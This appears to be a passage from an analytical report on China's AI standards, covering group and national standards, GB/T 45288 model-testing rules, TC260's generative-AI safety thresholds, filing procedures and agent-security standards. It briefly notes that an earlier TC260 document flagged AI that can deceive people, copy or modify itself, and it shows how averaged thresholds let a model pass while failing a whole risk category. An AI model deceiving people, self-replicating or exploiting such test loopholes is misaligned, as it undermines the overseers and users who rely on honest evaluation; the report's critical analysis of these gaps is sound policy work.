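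By contrast, Zheng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Research on the Standardization Development Status, Challenges, and Countermeasures of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that there are clearly too few standards for generative AI technology and services. They compared work in China, the EU, the US, Japan and international bodies, and found that standardisation was still at an early stage. They may be right about many applications, but a shortage of standards doesn't look like the main problem in evaluating language models. T/ISC 0076—2025 came out two weeks after GB/T 45288.2—2025, the national standard on evaluating large models, but doesn't list it among its references. Closer agreement on limits and test questions would probably help buyers more than another framework.

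Some of the same organisations also help draft standards for different issuers. Baidu helped draft both T/ISC 0076—2025 and T/CFEII 0019—2024. The research centre for industrial information security listed first among the drafters of T/CFEII 0019—2024 also led one of the China Mobile Communications Association's three AI standards of August 2026. The issuer's name is therefore a poor guide to whose expertise or interests went into a text, and the list of drafters is a better one.

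That last standard, T/ZGCMCA 028-2025, is also one of the few known to be used commercially, in the Beijing firm's assessments. According to 中华网, it grades companies from L1 to L5 on their technology, operations and governance, and on how far AI is part of the business. The grade describes the company, so an L5 company could still use a model that gives wrong answers. A companion standard grades suppliers of AI services on consulting, implementation, testing, operational support and security, and its stated purposes include helping customers choose a supplier.

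## National AI standards and TC260, 2023 to 2026

China's government began work on standards for testing large models in May 2023. That July, a national coordinating group under SAC's guidance chose Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba to lead a task force on these standards, as Liao reported in *Baidu, Huawei, and Alibaba to Spearhead China's Effort to Draw Up LLM Standards* (2023). All three companies develop large models, which would also have to be tested.

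### The GB/T 45288 series

The main result so far is GB/T 45288, a series of recommended national standards on large models from TC28/SC42, the national subcommittee for AI. Part 1 sets general requirements, Part 2 covers testing, and Part 3 grades the maturity of a provider's services. Parts on computer vision and on models that combine text, images and sound are still to come.

SAMR and SAC issued Part 2 on 28 February 2025, according to the cover of GB/T 45288.2—2025. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) dates all three parts to 29 December 2025, which must be wrong for at least Part 2. If Part 2 came from the work that began in May 2023, it took about 21 months.

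Part 2 divides a text model's abilities into twelve basic ones, such as summarising and translation, and five advanced ones, such as mathematics and writing code. Testers need at least 200 test items for each ability and must average the results of three runs. They can score answers automatically, have people score them, or have another large model score them, with human checks. The test data must include public and newly written questions, and testers must keep it up to date.

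These rules are stricter than those in the Internet Society of China's T/ISC 0076—2025, but the usefulness scale in Part 2 has the same gap, with no score that fits a half-useful answer. Part 2 also allows tests of advanced abilities only after a model has passed the basic ones, but does not define a pass.

More than 70 organisations helped draft Part 2, with the China Electronics Standardization Institute first on the list. One of them, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association, also issues group standards. The China Association for Standardization is not on the list.

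### The national plan and the official counts

The industry ministry's 2024 guide to AI standards sets the overall plan. It covers both the technology and its uses in particular industries, according to *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. SESEC reports that by 2026 China was to have at least 50 new national and sector standards and to have taken part in at least 20 international ones. Neither target includes group standards.

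Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2025) reports that the ministry also announced its own AI committee at the end of December 2024. The committee writes sector standards, while TC28/SC42 works mainly on national ones.

The official counts are hard to compare:

- In December 2025 the national AI system included 344 standards, 136 national and 208 sector, by SESEC's account. These were planned standards, and many were unfinished. The total had been 280 in July.
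- In June 2026 SAC reported that China had issued more than 40 national AI standards since the start of 2025, according to 第一财经's *2025年至今我国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准* (2026).
- In August 2026 a vice-minister of industry, Xin Guobin, put the number of "key" AI standards developed at nearly 200, as reported in 新华网's *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026).

The last figure has no breakdown, so it may include sector standards or even some group standards. China has probably met the target of 50, since SAC's figure is already close to that and excludes sector standards.

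### What TC260 requires of generative AI

On 29 February 2024, TC260, the cybersecurity committee, published TC260-003, a technical document with basic safety requirements for generative AI services. The committee can issue technical documents itself, but they are not national standards. The national version, GB/T 45654—2025, followed on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the national standard.

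Both texts list 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", from inciting subversion to spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information.

The national standard sets these limits for training data and answers:

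| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Not fixed | At most 5 percent illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 percent of each type | At least 98 percent acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90 percent free of the 31 risks |
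| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90 percent free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5 percent refused |

The questions come from banks that the provider has to build. The main bank needs at least 2,000 questions, including 50 for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the other risks. A second bank needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and a third needs at least 500 that it should answer. The provider should update all three every month. It also needs a library of at least 10,000 filtering keywords, updated weekly.

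The bank of questions that models should answer is a sensible addition. It covers subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religion, as well as gender and health. A model may refuse at most 15 of the 300 questions, so one that refused every question on a sensitive subject would fail.

The 90 percent threshold is an average over all the risks, so a model can pass while failing every question on one of them. In a bank of 2,000 questions with 50 on sex discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model could give a sexist answer to all 25 and still score 97.5 percent if its other answers were acceptable. The provider also writes the questions, so it can make them easy. TC260's limits are still an improvement on T/ISC 0076—2025, which sets no maximum for successful attacks.

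### How a recommended standard gets its force

GB/T 45654—2025 is only a recommended standard, but it gets its force from the filing that providers must complete under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. Under TC260-003, a provider that files must assess its service against the document and submit a report. The procedure is as follows:

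1. The provider, or an outside assessor it hires, marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and attaches evidence.
2. If a requirement is not met, the report must explain the reason. The provider can show that a different measure is equally safe, or describe how it plans to comply.
3. The report reaches an overall conclusion: the service meets all, some or none of the requirements. Clauses that are only recommendations don't affect this result.
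4. If the provider did the assessment itself, three people sign the report: its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment, and the person in charge of the legal part. The last two must be senior managers or the heads of cybersecurity and legal affairs respectively.

TC260-003 does not require the regulator to reject a service that meets only some of the requirements. But the provider has to admit any failure in writing to the office that handles its filing, and its legal representative has to sign the admission. Few companies would want to do that, and those that did would presumably face questions.

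The national standard has the same purpose. According to its introduction, it is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports filing and registration. A company that builds a public chatbot therefore has a strong reason to follow it, even though it carries the same GB/T label as standards whose use nobody checks. A tool used only by a company's own engineers would probably fall outside this system.

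No similar procedure seems to exist for T/CAS standards. A provider could mention a T/CAS standard in its report as evidence of good practice, but that would not replace the assessment.

### Doubts about enforcement

CSET considers it unclear how far anyone can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models. The rules on personal data are a good example. The tester draws at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and every item with personal information must have the person's consent or another legal basis, with no 4 percent allowance. If one item in 1,000 broke this rule, a sample of 4,000 would contain no violations less than 2 percent of the time. Developers who train on large parts of the web would struggle to pass an honest test unless they relied heavily on the other legal grounds.

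The national standard is also looser than TC260-003 in some respects. Most of the numbers in the table are now in an annex "for reference", and only the 5 percent limit on data sources and the 90 percent threshold for answers are in the main text. Three other requirements have changed:

- TC260-003 required providers that build on another company's foundation model to use one that had been through filing. The main text of the national standard has no such rule.
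- Under the earlier document, a provider had to act, for example by suspending service, after a user entered illegal or harmful content three times in a row or five times in a day. Providers now set the number themselves.
- The earlier document advised providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons. The national standard's main text and list of risks leave this passage out.

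The last omission is the most surprising, because the passage was the only part of either text that directly addressed such dangers. Removing it changed little in the assessment, since it had no tests attached.

Chinese officials have been more concerned about gaps than about enforcement. At TC28/SC42's meetings in December 2025, which SESEC attended, Yang Lei of the China Electronics Standardization Institute described a shortage of high-quality Chinese training data. Yang and a colleague, Fan Kefeng, also complained that buyers could not judge how intelligent an "AI" product was because there was no common grading system. A series of standards for grading phones, televisions, glasses and other devices has since come out. 第一财经 reports that SAC expects the series to help expose "fake intelligence" products and support industrial policy. A device's grade could therefore matter to its maker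 even without a legal duty to have it graded.

### Standards for agents

China's standards work on AI agents has begun with guidance documents. In December 2025, SESEC listed seven planned documents on how agents connect to each other, covering topics from identity codes to the use of outside tools. SAMR has since released GB/Z 185—2026, a series on agent interoperability, according to an undated notice from CHEAA, the household appliance association. CHEAA calls the series national standards, but the GB/Z code means they are guidance documents. Experts at the December meetings expected that some of this guidance could become recommended or even mandatory standards after a trial period.

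On 27 June 2026 SAC (国家标准委, 2026) ordered a mandatory standard on agent security, 智能体应用安全基本要求 ("basic security requirements for agent applications"). The internet regulator is responsible for the standard, and TC260 will organise the work. The schedule allows 18 months, until about the end of 2027. Once the standard takes effect, it will bind suppliers of agents and set the minimum for group standards on the same points, including any from the China Association for Standardization.

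### Three ways to make a standard

TC260, TC28/SC42 and the association can all bring the same companies together, but the resulting standards have different standing.

| | TC260 | TC28/SC42 | The association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who convenes the work | A national committee guided by the internet regulator | A national subcommittee with its secretariat at the China Electronics Standardization Institute | The association, with drafting open to any group or individual in China |
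| Who approves the result | SAMR and SAC for national standards, TC260 for its own technical documents | SAMR and SAC | 75 percent of those at the association's review meeting |
| Time needed | 14 months from TC260-003 to the national standard | Perhaps 21 months for GB/T 45288.2 | No figures for the association, but six to ten months is typical of group standards |
| Subject matter in AI | Safety and security | Models, chips, agents, data, risk management and uses in industry | No known standard on large models |
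| If a company does not comply | Possible trouble with its filing, and a ban on supply under a mandatory standard | No penalty, unless a contract, tender or public declaration refers to the standard | The same as for TC28/SC42's recommended standards |

The companies that write the national standards are often the same ones that write group standards. GB/T 45654—2025 has 41 drafting organisations, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. These companies have an interest in rules they can meet. But the list also includes two organisations that are not vendors, a police research institute and the national computer emergency response centre. No comparable organisation was among the 20 companies that drafted the smart-home group standard T/CAS 979—2024.

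### From group standard to national standard

A group standard can gain the higher status through adoption (采信), which turns it into a recommended national standard. The usual route, under SAMR's *国家标准管理办法* (2022), runs from a proposal through project approval, drafting, public comment and technical review to publication. Adoption is faster because the draft already exists:

1. A society publishes a group standard and applies for its conversion. The subject must need uniform technical requirements across the country, which is the general condition for a recommended national standard. SAC's interim provisions on adoption (推荐性国家标准采信团体标准暂行规定) govern the rest of the process.
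2. SAC places the standard on an adoption plan and assigns it to the national technical committee for the subject, sometimes with a second committee.
3. The national committee works with the society and the original drafters on public comment and technical review.
4. SAC approves the text and gives it a GB/T number. The standard remains voluntary.

The national committee has considerable influence over the text, which it did not write, because it must organise the review before the text can become a national standard.

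SAC's first batch for 2026 has 76 projects, all with a six-month schedule. 国家标准委 (2026) issued the notice on 28 January and told the committees to keep strictly to the timetable. The first project is the architecture of SparkLink (星闪), a short-range wireless system. Its group standard, T/XS 40001-2023, came from an industry alliance and lists Huawei first among the drafters. TC28 is the main committee for the project. TC260 is the second committee and has no other project in the batch.

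Age does not seem to matter much. One of the group standards dates from 2017, while 14 are from 2025 and had been out for about a year at most. Only eleven societies have projects in the batch, and three account for 47 of the 76 projects: a materials-testing alliance (19), the SparkLink alliance (15) and a semiconductor alliance (13).

None of the 76 is a T/CAS standard. Searching the list for "T/CAS" can also match T/CASAS, the code of the semiconductor alliance, which is unrelated to the association.

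No title in the batch mentions artificial intelligence or large models either. The closest are a standard for grading the quality of 3D digital humans and three on "digital retina" systems, which handle video. Those three carry the code T/AI, which belongs to an audio and video technology alliance. The China Electronics Standardization Association has many large-model standards, but its three projects in the batch are all on blockchain.

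No second batch seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Group standards on AI can also influence national ones without being formally adopted. SESEC reports that a national project on the maturity of companies' AI use began in October 2025 and builds on a group standard from January 2025. SESEC credits that group standard to TC28/SC42, but national subcommittees do not issue group standards, so a society presumably published it.

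If the China Association for Standardization proposed a large-model standard for adoption, SAC would probably send it to TC28, which received the digital-human and digital-retina projects, or to TC260 if it dealt with safety. Either committee would then have to compare it with its own national standards.
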